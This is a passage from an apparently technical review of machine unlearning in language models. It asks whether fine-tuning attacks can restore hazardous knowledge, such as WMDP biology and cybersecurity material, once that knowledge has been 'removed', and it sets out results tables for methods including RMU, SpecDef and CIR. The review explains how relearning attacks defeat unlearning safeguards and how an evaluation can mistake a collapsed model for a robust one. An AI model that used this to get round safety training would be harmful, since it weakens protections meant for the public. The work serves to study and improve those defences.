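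Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to create this separation. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on the retain set, and another rewards distance from the original weights. These two resisted relearning best. A third method, which raises the loss halfway along the line, built the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little and resisted less well. Distance therefore predicted resistance better than the barrier did. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so general damage may explain part of their resistance.

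Distance between weights alone can't prove that knowledge was removed. Swapping two neurons in a network, together with all their connections, changes many weights, but the network gives the same answers and loses no knowledge. In these experiments, the comparison with the retrained classifier is still better evidence.

It isn't clear why distance should slow relearning much. In the two-weight example, doubling the starting distance adds only about 10% to the number of steps (7 on top of 66, and 693 on top of 6,905). The larger moves may matter because they take the weights into a different valley of the loss, which would be consistent with the barriers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, doubt that distance offers much protection in large pretrained models. Such models usually start close to good weights for a new task, and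 methods that used gradient ascent to increase the distance have not worked well.

### Flat regions of the loss

Other researchers try to leave the unlearned model in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss on the forget set. They hope that ordinary fine-tuning will then change the weights too little to bring the knowledge back. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one such approach, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*.

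A flat region slows training at a fixed learning rate because its gradients are small. But if all the curvatures are a hundred times smaller, the condition number is unchanged, and a learning rate a hundred times higher gives the same progress per step. Rosati and colleagues make a similar objection, although they think flattening only certain directions might give some resistance. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, SAM sometimes reduced relearning slightly, but it often made the model less useful.

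Wang and colleagues propose a related method called invariant LLM unlearning. They add a penalty to the unlearning loss,

λ‖∇ℓ(w∘θ; D)‖², with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1,

where D is a fine-tuning dataset, ℓ is the model's loss on it, w is a number that scales the model's predictions and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a slight change in w would not alter the loss on D, at least to a first approximation. It is therefore meant to keep the model from moving when somebody fine-tunes it. One dataset unrelated to the forgotten material was enough to help against other datasets too.

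Wang and colleagues report that the penalty improved robustness over RMU on WMDP by an average of 23% across six fine-tuning tasks. The models still learned those tasks well, which is some evidence against general damage. But the penalty doesn't require removing the hazardous knowledge from the weights.

In the tests on Zephyr-7B, RMU's unlearning also wore off faster than NPO's during fine-tuning on maths problems. Fan and colleagues had found the opposite on Qwen2.5-14B, so a method's resistance on one model may be a poor predictor of its resistance on another.

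### Layered inhibitors

Knowledge could also return slowly because several separate mechanisms hide it. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor that suppresses all the forgotten facts. Training on a few of those facts would remove the inhibitor, and the rest would return.

Their method divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. With two parts, A and B, it first unlearns A while training the model to keep B, then unlearns both. The first stage should create an inhibitor for A alone. Later retraining on B should remove whatever suppresses B but leave the inhibitor for A in place.

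Qian and colleagues tested this on a language model with 4,288 parameters and three tokens, a, b and r. They used a bigram task, in which each token depends only on the one before it. In the training sequences, a and b were each followed by r 90% of the time, while r was usually followed by a or b with equal probability. Unlearning trained the model to give all three tokens the same probability after a or b, while keeping its predictions after r. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs with different random seeds.

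| Stage | Ordinary unlearning | Layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what follows b, after unlearning | 34% | 33% |
| The same, after relearning only what follows a | 78% | 53% |
| Predicting what follows a, after unlearning | 33% | 34% |
| The same, after relearning only what follows b | 76% | 51% |

The original model scored 91% on both tasks. Layered unlearning cut the recovery by more than half, although the models started from almost the same accuracy. In both cases, some of the rise in accuracy may be new learning, since a and b follow the same rule and a model that never knew it might learn it from one and apply it to the other.

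In a simpler classifier of points on a plane, the barrier worked in only one direction. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A to 30%, compared with 93% after ordinary unlearning, but relearning A raised accuracy on B to 96%. Qian and colleagues found a similar one-way pattern when they applied layered RMU to Zephyr-7B. Training the model on the parts that were unlearned earlier brought back the later ones, but training on the later parts brought back much less of the earlier ones.

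If the inhibitor account is right, layered unlearning hides knowledge more thoroughly without removing it. A tester who had only the last part of the forget set would see weak recovery and might conclude that the rest was gone. Qian and colleagues also fine-tuned layered models on ordinary text from the later parts instead of multiple-choice questions. Performance on the earlier parts was 10% higher on average, so training on the questions alone had evidently not brought back everything the model could recover. Deeb and Roger had expected their test to work less well if unlearning hid facts separately, which layered unlearning partly does.

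### The limits of slowing training

Researchers can also slow fine-tuning on purpose without changing what the model does. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 2, they can replace that weight with two weights, 0.001 and 2,000, applied one after the other. The output is the same, but a small change in the first weight now has 2,000 times as much effect on it. For a squared loss, the largest curvature becomes about four million times larger, and the highest learning rate that doesn't make training diverge falls by the same factor.

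SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, does this to whole layers. It greatly enlarges some of the factors by which a layer stretches its inputs, then adds another layer that cancels the enlargement. Enlarging the factors a billionfold changed the model's scores on five benchmarks, including WMDP, by no more than a point. Rosati and colleagues also applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had already unlearned hazardous biology. With the factors enlarged 10,000-fold, fine-tuning broke the model within about ten steps at every learning rate they tried, and its score stayed below 20%.

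SpecDef is the clearest example of training resistance without removal. It leaves the model's answers unchanged, so whatever knowledge the model had is still there. Rosati and colleagues count a model that breaks during fine-tuning as a successful defence. That makes sense if the aim is to stop misuse, but the breakage isn't evidence that knowledge was removed. SpecDef also blocks training on harmless material, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

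They also prove that this kind of protection is limited. Under standard assumptions about a network's other parts, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without bound while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. An attacker who understands such a change can restore fast training by making the model larger, which takes resources in proportion to its size. Slower training may therefore prevent accidents and discourage less skilled attackers, but it can't guarantee security against determined ones. Making the model larger won't by itself restore facts that are really missing.

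Rosati and colleagues also tested ten earlier methods on WMDP's biology questions. They fine-tuned each model at five learning rates, with three random seeds, and counted the steps until it scored above 60%. Most of the unlearned models did not reach this score at the lowest rate, but all did at the highest, which was 30 times greater. The table gives averages for some of the models. TAR is a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and the filtered model comes from *Deep Ignorance*.

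| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 65% after 23 steps |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | 63% after 46 steps |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 44% after 510 steps | 62% after 50 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 62% after 66 steps |
| Filtered model | 41% | not reported | 62% after 126 steps |

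At the lowest rate, TAR's result looks much like the hypothetical safety team's. The result at the higher rate shows that the flat curve came from the test's low learning rate. If progress depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, TAR would need about 1,980 steps at the lowest rate to match its progress in 66 steps at the highest. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a 510-step test at the lowest rate could detect almost no relearning.

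The filtered model also passed 60% at the highest rate, so TAR's quick rise doesn't by itself prove that it had kept the knowledge. With the filtered model as a rough reference, savings are 0.82 for RMU and 0.48 for TAR, which suggests that both had kept something useful. But these figures don't measure how much each model had kept, because the filtered model had a different design and training history and started much closer to 60%.

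## When does general damage to the model block relearning?

Structural damage can flatten a relearning curve just as training resistance does, but it affects more than the target.

### How the damage spreads

Gradient ascent is especially likely to cause such damage, because it has no natural stopping point and pushes harder as the model forgets. If the model gives the correct next token a score z, which translates into a probability p, the slope of the loss is

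∂(−log p)/∂z = −(1 − p).

Ordinary training raises z, so the push on z weakens as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers z instead, so the push strengthens as p falls towards 0, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.999 when p is 0.001.

In an extreme example, Ataee and Triantafillou ran 500 steps of gradient ascent with a retain term on Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's perplexity on hazardous text rose by a factor of about 10⁷². Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by about 166. A model that guessed evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of just under 12. Perplexity on unrelated Wikipedia text also rose about a thousandfold.

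The damage reaches unrelated text because different texts use the same weights. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights. A training step on one text changes the layer's output for that text, and it also changes the output for any other text with input x′, by

(x · x′) / (x · x)

times as much. Suppose that a passage on virology gives the input (3, 1, 0) and a recipe gives (3, 0, 1), where the first number stands for something the texts share, such as English grammar. The ratio is 9/10, so a step aimed at the virology has 90% as much effect on the recipe in that layer. Training on a retain set can correct some of this, but mainly for texts like those in the set.

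### When relearning fails

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compares damage that relearning undoes with damage that it doesn't. Let E(θ, T) be a model's accuracy on task T, and let θ₀, θᵤ and θᵣ be its weights before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. The paper then defines

Δᵤ(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θᵤ, T) and Δᵣ(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θᵣ, T).

Forgetting is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large on both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero, and irreversible if a large drop remains. The definitions have no exact cut-offs for "large" or "close to zero". "Irreversible" means only that brief fine-tuning, on no more text than the model was supposed to forget, failed to restore the score.

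The main experiments used the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. It had to forget abstracts of scientific papers and code from GitHub, in up to 100 successive requests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the whole forget set. The table shows accuracy after gradient ascent and after relearning. CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning with five options per question, so guessing gives 20%. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems.

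| Learning rate and requests | Forget set | Retain set | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 73.1% | 39.6% |
| 0.000003, 100 requests | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 69.5% → 73.4% | 12.3% → 39.9% |
| 0.000005, 100 requests | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 19.6% → 70.2% | 0.0% → 39.9% |
| 0.00003, 6 requests | 36.3% → 70.5% | 36.1% → 58.7% | 69.1% → 64.5% | 5.8% → 18.4% |
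| 0.00003, 100 requests | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 19.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Before relearning, the models unlearned over 100 requests at learning rates of 0.000005 and 0.00003 looked almost equally damaged. Both scored at chance on CommonsenseQA and solved no maths problems. Relearning then brought the model with the lower rate back to 80.0% on the forget set, but the other to only 2.1%.

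The second result is the most extreme case of weak relearning, but it isn't evidence of removal. A model that had lost only these abstracts and this code could still read English and answer simple questions. Even after relearning on the forget set, the collapsed model had a perplexity of about 137,000 on that text. That is worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of 64,000 because Yi-6B has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens.

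Part of the failure may come from the relearning itself. The paper's tables pair each unlearning run with relearning at the same learning rate, so the most damaged model also had the roughest repair. After six requests at 0.00003, gradient difference had left the model almost intact, with 77.0% on the forget set. Fine-tuning on that same set then lowered the score to 61.6%, and accuracy on the maths problems fell from 37.8% to 7.3%. If relearning at this rate can harm a nearly healthy model, a gentler run might restore more of the collapsed one. (The tables disagree on a few other results. In one of them, a model trained on random labels for six requests scored 72.7% after unlearning, in another 0.4%. They agree on the figures used here for gradient ascent and gradient difference.)

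Other models showed the same contrast. After 100 requests at 0.000006, Llama-3-8B's score on the forget set fell from 76.4% to 0.4%, and relearning brought it back to 76.5%. At 0.00005, the score fell to zero and stayed there after relearning. Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-3B behaved similarly.

But the point at which relearning stops working depends on the model and the material it is made to forget. Yi-6B recovered fully from 100 unlearning requests at a learning rate of 0.000005. Unlearning competition maths at the same rate cut Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero. Relearning restored the score to 77.8% after 6 unlearning requests but left it at zero after 100. A developer therefore can't assume that a learning rate that was safe in one published experiment will be safe for another model.

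Gentler methods did less damage at the high rate. After 100 requests at 0.00003, RMU had lowered Yi-6B's accuracy to 5.1% on the retain set and 2.3% on the forget set. Relearning raised accuracy on the retain set to 56.8%, recovering 86% of the loss, and on the forget set to 45.5%, recovering 56%. Some of the forget-set loss may therefore have been harder to restore than the rest. Without a reference model, we can't tell whether that part was gone or only slow to return.

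A tester who used only a privacy test would report that the collapsed Yi-6B had fully recovered after relearning, even though the model had stopped working. The test uses token probabilities to guess whether the model trained on a text. It was right about 71% of the time for the original model and 26% for the collapsed one. After relearning it was right 74.5% of the time, although the model still scored only 2.1% on the forget set. The paper attributes this to relearning raising the probabilities of the forget set faster than those of the retain set, which makes the two easy to tell apart even when the model predicts both very badly.

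*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also looks for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, which is the outcome developers want. It finds one apparent case, which combines gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights judged most influential. In one run, Yi-6B's score on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. In another, the score fell to 37.8%, and training on part of the retain set raised it to 46.9%.

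The paper is right to call this case only "seemingly irreversible". The relearning data for these runs contained none of the forget set, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was usually enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14.1 points in the first run and 9.6 in the second. These drops are much milder than collapse, but forgetting only counts as non-catastrophic if the drop is close to zero.

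### Measuring the damage inside the model

Two collapsed models can have nearly the same scores, so *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also examines activations. The researchers ran the same texts through the original and altered models and compared each layer's activations in four ways.

PCA similarity compares the direction in which activations vary most in the original and altered models, and equals 1 if this direction hasn't changed. PCA shift measures how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether texts that produced similar activations in the original model still do so in the altered one. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the pattern of similarities is the same. Fisher information measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight.

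The paper reduces the PCA shift to a single number, the mean PCA distance,

d = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ′ − pᵢ‖,

where L is the number of layers, and pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the positions of layer i's average activation before and after the change. Over four random seeds, gradient ascent on Yi-6B at 0.000005 gave an average distance of 11.5, which fell to 1.4 after relearning. At 0.00003 the distance was 133, and relearning only brought it down to 105. In this comparison the distance did what accuracy couldn't, and separated the recoverable model from the other one before anyone tried to repair them.

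The distance doesn't work as a general scale, though. It seems useful mainly for comparing different strengths of one method on one model. Gradient ascent moved Qwen3-14B by 40 and the model recovered fully, but it moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 34 and accuracy stayed at 0.2%. Even within one model, a larger distance can go with better recovery. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a low rate produced a distance of 2.6 and lowered accuracy on the forget set to zero, and relearning then raised accuracy to 77.2%. NPO at a high rate produced a distance of 1.3, and relearning raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%.

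The paper attributes the sharp difference between mild and severe damage to changes compounding across many layers. Suppose a network has 32 layers, each of which multiplies its input by 1. If unlearning changes every factor to 1.01, the output rises by 37%, close to the 32% sum of the separate changes. If it changes every factor to 1.1, the separate changes add up to 320%, but the output rises by about 2,000%. Real layers do far more than multiply by a number, and the paper offers this argument as an intuition. Still, the argument suggests why a sixfold increase in the learning rate could make much more than six times the difference.

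### Where the change falls

A tester also needs to know whether unlearning changed mainly the target or the whole model. TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's evaluation, tries to measure this with Fisher information. For a set of texts C, the value for weight i is

Fᵢ(C; θ) = average over C of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

where L is the loss on a text. A high value means that a small change in the weight would alter the loss a lot. The shift caused by unlearning is

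ΔF(C) = ‖F(C; θ) − F(C; θ′)‖ / ‖F(C; θ)‖ × 100%,

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after. Ataee and Triantafillou work with these values on a logarithmic scale, which is presumably why even a wrecked model shows a shift of only about 15%.

They calculate the shift for three sets of texts: the hazardous material, neighbouring material from the same fields that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. They then put each unlearned model into one of four classes, testing them in this order:

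| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts are below 1.5% |
| Globally destructive | The general shift is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two |
| Partially localised | The shift is smaller on neighbouring than on hazardous text |
| Collateral dominant | The shift is at least as large on neighbouring text as on hazardous text |

The exact cut-off of 0.75 is arbitrary. Among 65 models that unlearning had clearly changed, none had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any cut-off in that range would sort them the same way.

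On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted the hazardous text by 7.1%, the neighbouring text by 6.0% and Wikipedia by 0.2%, so it counts as partially localised. Gradient ascent shifted them by 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, so it counts as globally destructive. The Wikipedia figure for gradient ascent has a margin of error of 16 points because it comes from only three samples of text, but the thousandfold rise in perplexity on Wikipedia supports the same conclusion. A method's class also depends on the model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

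Ataee and Triantafillou then tried to make 11 of their 12 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B relearn. They fine-tuned each on 50 hazardous documents for five passes, or about 65 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The results fall into three groups:

| Unlearned models | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that barely changed | up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
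| RMU, NPO and three others | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

A ranking by points regained would make the first and last groups look equally resistant, even though the first had lost almost nothing and the last had lost about as much as a model can lose on these questions.

The other results differ even more once we account for how much accuracy each model had lost. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 55%, to the level of guessing, so the original score was near 56% and the model lost about 31 points. Relearning restored at most 1.2 of them. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, lost about 30 points, and the same relearning restored 30.2. The two models had scored almost the same on these questions before relearning, but they differed in their shift on Wikipedia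 text, which was 15.3% for gradient ascent and 0.5% for Adaptive-RMU.

Across the 11 models, those that shifted more on hazardous text tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65). This seems to contradict *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, where models that changed more internally recovered less. Both results could hold if recovery first rises and then falls as the amount of change increases. A model that barely changed has nothing to regain, one that changed moderately can regain a lot, and one that changed drastically everywhere can't regain much. Eleven models are too few to establish such a curve, especially since three are close to zero on both measures.

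All this relearning used one model and one fixed budget. Ataee and Triantafillou deliberately chose an attack that needs little compute, and they accept that a stronger one would recover more from every model. The relearning had about an eighth as many steps as the unlearning. That alone doesn't explain why the gradient ascent model failed to recover, because the RMU model had unlearned for just as many steps, at five times the learning rate, and still regained about everything it had lost.

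They also warn that a shift in Fisher information doesn't prove removal. The measure would change whether the model had lost the knowledge, suppressed it, or come to express it through different weights. The formula uses only the size of the difference, so it doesn't show whether the loss became more or less sensitive to the weights. A large shift on Wikipedia text is therefore best taken as a warning that a flat relearning curve may reflect collapse.

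### Broken models that look robust

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) write that "a utility-collapsed model is not meaningfully robust", and they leave such models out of their rankings. They challenge the idea that moving the weights further from the original makes relearning harder, which Siddiqui and colleagues had tested on image classifiers.

They propose to look at which weights moved. For the weight Wᵢⱼ, which carries input j to output i, they calculate two kinds of importance,

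Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · aⱼ / bⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · bⱼ / aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the typical size of input j on the forget set and bⱼ its size on the retain set. F is high for weights that matter more to the forgotten material, and R is high for those that matter more to everything else. With D for the squared change in every weight, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The score is high if unlearning mainly changed the first kind of weight. Such a change should survive fine-tuning on retained text, because a training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so it barely changes weights whose inputs are inactive on that text. The protection weakens if the attacker has some of the forgotten text, which makes those inputs active again.

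The second term is meant to detect broken models. Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until its weights had moved almost as far as under their own unlearning method. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, then dropped another 2.7 points after fine-tuning on retained data. The noisy model had forgotten almost nothing, yet it looked at least as robust as a properly unlearned one when judged by distance moved and points regained. The first term alone would also have ranked it above their own method. With both terms, the noisy model scored 0.39 and their method scored 9.20 (both multiplied by 100).

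They also tested FRAG on 30 working models that had unlearned TOFU authors. Its rank correlation with the amount relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. However, FRAG is much better at separating methods that edit a few chosen weights from methods that change all the weights slightly than it is at ranking methods within the second group. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all scored close to zero.

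Their own method, forget-retain pruning, sets the weights with a high F and a low R to zero. Its results show how hard it is to make a model resist relearning without damaging it. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B after it unlearned a tenth of the TOFU authors. Extraction strength is roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word, and utility combines nine measures of what the model should keep. Relearning consisted of one pass of training on the retain set.

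| Weights set to zero | Utility after unlearning | Extraction strength before relearning | Extraction strength after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (retrained without the authors) | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| 0.5%, chosen by the method | 0.544 | 0.163 | 0.219 |
| 3%, chosen by the method | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.100 |
| 10%, chosen by the method | 0.143 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| 3%, the largest weights | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

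The last model relearned least, but it was useless. With the same 3% pruning, choosing the weights carefully kept the model working, but its utility was still almost a third below the retrained model's. Each increase in pruning reduced both relearning and utility. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this loss of utility and advise developers to prune no more than necessary. Some of the method's resistance to relearning may therefore come from damage to the model. At 10% pruning, the final extraction strength is close to the retrained model's. Removal would predict that result, but so would the loss of three-quarters of a model's general usefulness.

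### Loss of plasticity

None of these experiments shows directly that the damaged models had become worse at learning. The collapsed Yi-6B may have had too much to relearn. A new network with random weights would also fail to learn English from a small collection of abstracts and code, even though its ability to learn would be intact. Researchers say a network has lost plasticity when it learns more slowly than a new one would. They know this mainly from continual learning, in which one network trains on a long series of tasks and often learns the later ones more slowly.

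One possible cause is inactive units. Many networks pass each unit's input z through the function max(0, z). If unlearning pushes z below zero for every text, the unit's output and gradient are always 0, so further training on those texts can't adjust its incoming weights. Llama and similar models use a smoother function, z·σ(z), which isn't completely flat over any range. But its slope at z = −10 is only about −0.0004, so a unit pushed that far would learn extremely slowly under plain gradient descent.

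Relearning can also be slow because the weights have grown too large. When a layer's output is normalised, multiplying all the layer's weights by c leaves the result unchanged but divides the gradient by c. Each step of plain gradient descent is then c times smaller, and its size relative to the weights is c² times smaller. With weights ten times as large, the layer would learn a hundred times more slowly. Adam and similar optimisers rescale the gradient, which reduces the slowdown to about ten times.

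A third candidate is falling rank, meaning that the activations come to vary in fewer directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total size of the singular values that belongs to direction i, one common measure is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

This measure is 4 when the four directions are equal, and about 1.2 when one takes 97% and the others 1% each. In the second case, later layers receive almost the same signal for every text, which makes it hard to train the model to respond differently to different texts. A model that answers every question with one repeated word might be in this state, or it could have a fault only in its last layers.

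These causes should slow learning on new material as well as on the target, unless the damage is confined to the parts of the network that the target uses. A high condition number, by contrast, can slow learning on the target alone.

No published study seems to have measured the share of inactive units, the size of the weights and the effective rank together in unlearned language models, and none of the three studies above reports any of them. However, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that aggressive unlearning left the predictions permanently less sensitive to the weights, as measured by Fisher information. Fisher information is an average of squared gradients, so the gradients had shrunk. Inactive units would have this effect, but so would other changes, such as a general flattening of the loss.

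Chen and colleagues' results make weight growth an unlikely cause in at least one case. Gradient ascent moved the weights of Llama-3.2-1B by an average distance of 0.875, while setting the largest 3% of one group of weights to zero moved them by 236. The full set of weights must be at least as large as the part that pruning removed, so gradient ascent can't have increased its overall size by more than about 0.4%. Yet gradient ascent cut the model's utility to a third of the retrained model's. Individual layers could have grown by more than 0.4%, and the calculation doesn't apply to the Yi-6B model, which went through 100 requests at a much higher total dose.

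The three studies also did not measure how quickly the damaged models learned a control task. They can therefore show that a model collapsed and that a given amount of fine-tuning failed to repair it, but not whether the collapse made it less able to learn.

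## When does repairing damage bring the knowledge back?

Severe damage can stop a model from relearning, but slight damage seems to make relearning easier. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) found that unlearning became easier to reverse once it had harmed a model's general performance by as little as 0.1%.

### Fifty runs and a 0.1% threshold

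Sondej and Yang ran unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B 50 times, each time trying to remove the knowledge needed to answer WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They split each run at the point where the retain loss, here the model's loss on ordinary web text about computing, first rose 0.1% above its starting value. They recorded the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions at that point, then continued unlearning. Afterwards, they fine-tuned every model on hazardous facts that were not in the test, as Deeb and Roger had done, until recovery levelled off.

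Fine-tuning restored some of the lost accuracy, but at most up to the level at the split:

accuracy after fine-tuning ≤ accuracy when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%.

Suppose a model scores 60% at first, 40% at the split and 28% when unlearning ends. Fine-tuning might then recover the 12 points it lost after the split, bringing it back to 40%, but no further. Judging by this test, the 20 points it lost before the split are gone for good.

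Sondej and Yang think this explains why Deeb and Roger could recover so much, since Deeb and Roger allowed 5% disruption. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Deeb and Roger limited the fall in accuracy on the retain set, not the rise in loss.

### How new data can repair an old fact

Their explanation uses the example of unlearning that the capital of France is Paris. Unlearning has to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The model could lose the link between France and Paris, which is specific to this fact. It could also lose some of its general ability to interpret the word "capital" or to follow "is" with an answer.

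Using the small model Llama-3.2-1B, Sondej and Yang compared the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" with other unlearning updates. Its cosine similarity with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 0.84, meaning the two pointed in similar directions. Its similarity with the update for the Paris fact in Portuguese was only 0.04. The English Paris update was therefore much closer to the update for a different fact in the same wording than to the update for the same fact in another language.

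They describe the first result as unlearning Madrid "84% as strongly" as Paris, which goes a little too far. If g₁ is the gradient for Paris and g₂ the gradient for Madrid, a small step that unlearns Paris affects Madrid

(g₁ · g₂) / (g₁ · g₁) = cos(g₁, g₂) × ‖g₂‖ / ‖g₁‖

times as much. This equals 0.84 only if the two gradients are equally long. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, the follow-up paper, describe the figure more carefully as an overlap between gradients and point out that it involved no unlearning run.

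If unlearning mostly damages what the facts share, training on other facts can repair it. For example, training on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain would restore the model's use of "capital", and "Paris" would return even though it wasn't in the new data. This fits Yoon and colleagues' experiment, in which questions about other invented authors restored the stock phrase that introduced each name.

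*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar explanation for collapse, the more severe kind of damage. In the question "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and the word "killed" concern the target, but the unlearning loss also disturbs the model's use of "when", "did" and "get". On this view, collapse begins in the same way as repairable damage but goes further.

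### Removing the shared part first

Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), tries to leave the shared parts alone. The update to a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input activations and the gradients at its output. CIR finds the directions in which each of these varies most across the unlearning texts, on the assumption that common directions are unlikely to be specific to one fact. It then subtracts them:

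a′ = a − (a · m)m, then a″ = a′ − Σ (a′ · vᵢ)vᵢ,

where a is the activation, m is the average activation scaled to length 1, and the vᵢ are the top principal components. Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, then calculate the update from what remains.

In the earlier example, the virology passage had the input (3, 1, 0) and the recipe had (3, 0, 1), so an ordinary step aimed at the virology had 90% as much effect on the recipe. If CIR removes the first component, the step uses (0, 1, 0) instead and has no effect on the recipe. Its effect on the virology is also ten times smaller, so unlearning needs larger steps or more of them.

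In the main comparison, Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered accuracy by no more than one point within that limit, so they let these two methods raise the loss by 3%. Even so, they report that the reduction in accuracy measured after fine-tuning was 80 times as large with CIR as with the better of the two on biology, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. An earlier abstract of the paper gave these ratios as 30 and 6.

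These ratios are less precise than they look because the rival methods barely lowered accuracy. If CIR lowers accuracy by 40 points, the ratio is 80 when its rival lowers it by half a point, but only 40 when the rival lowers it by one point. It is safer to conclude that CIR's unlearning survived the attack and that the other methods' unlearning mostly didn't.

### How far to trust the threshold

Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and say it was the highest at which the pattern held. Some such threshold was almost bound to exist, because if they had split every run at the very start, the pattern would only have required that fine-tuning on other facts not raise a model above its original score. The result also shows that models had already lost accuracy by the 0.1% mark and did not regain it. Testing whether 0.1% is the right limit for other runs would require new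 runs.

All 50 runs also used variants of CIR on one model and one subject. The losses and settings varied, and some runs skipped training on the retain set, but none used plain NPO or RMU. CIR's developers also have an interest in the claim, because a rule that forbids even slight disruption favours CIR, which they designed to avoid disruption.

Timing is another possible explanation, because disruption builds up during a run and so the disruptive part always comes last. Sondej and colleagues report that longer runs make the model forget more at first but resist relearning less, and they suspect that later updates are less robust than earlier ones. The 50 runs don't show whether those updates are fragile because they disrupt the model or for some other reason, such as that little specific to the facts is left to change.

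A reader of *Unlearning needs to be more selective*, a 2025 progress report on the method that preceded CIR, also asked whether the apparent resistance came from too little relearning. This is less of a concern for the 50 runs, because each attack continued until it converged. But CIR mainly changes low-variance directions, where relearning should be slowest. A plateau is good evidence that more fine-tuning of this kind would recover little more, though other data might still bring the facts back.

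*RepSelect* offers better evidence for the mechanism because it examines where the changes fall as well as when. The researchers ranked directions in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by how much activations varied along them on the hazardous text. Counting only the part of each weight update within the directions they analysed, they then measured the share that lay in the top 50. It was 34% for a fine-tuning attacker, 33–41% for the ordinary unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect, which replaces CIR's complete removal of common directions with a softer reduction. Ordinary unlearning and relearning therefore overlap in what they change, as the repair account predicts. This overlap doesn't show that relearning moves the weights back, although Kodama and colleagues saw that happen in their tiny networks.

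But the same paper weakens the simple version of the 2025 claim. Its experiments stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had diverged from the original model's by 0.01, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Within this small limit, some ordinary methods matched RepSelect at suppressing the model's tendency to give abusive advice about animals. Fine-tuning then fully reversed the unlearning from these ordinary methods, so keeping disruption low did not make it robust.

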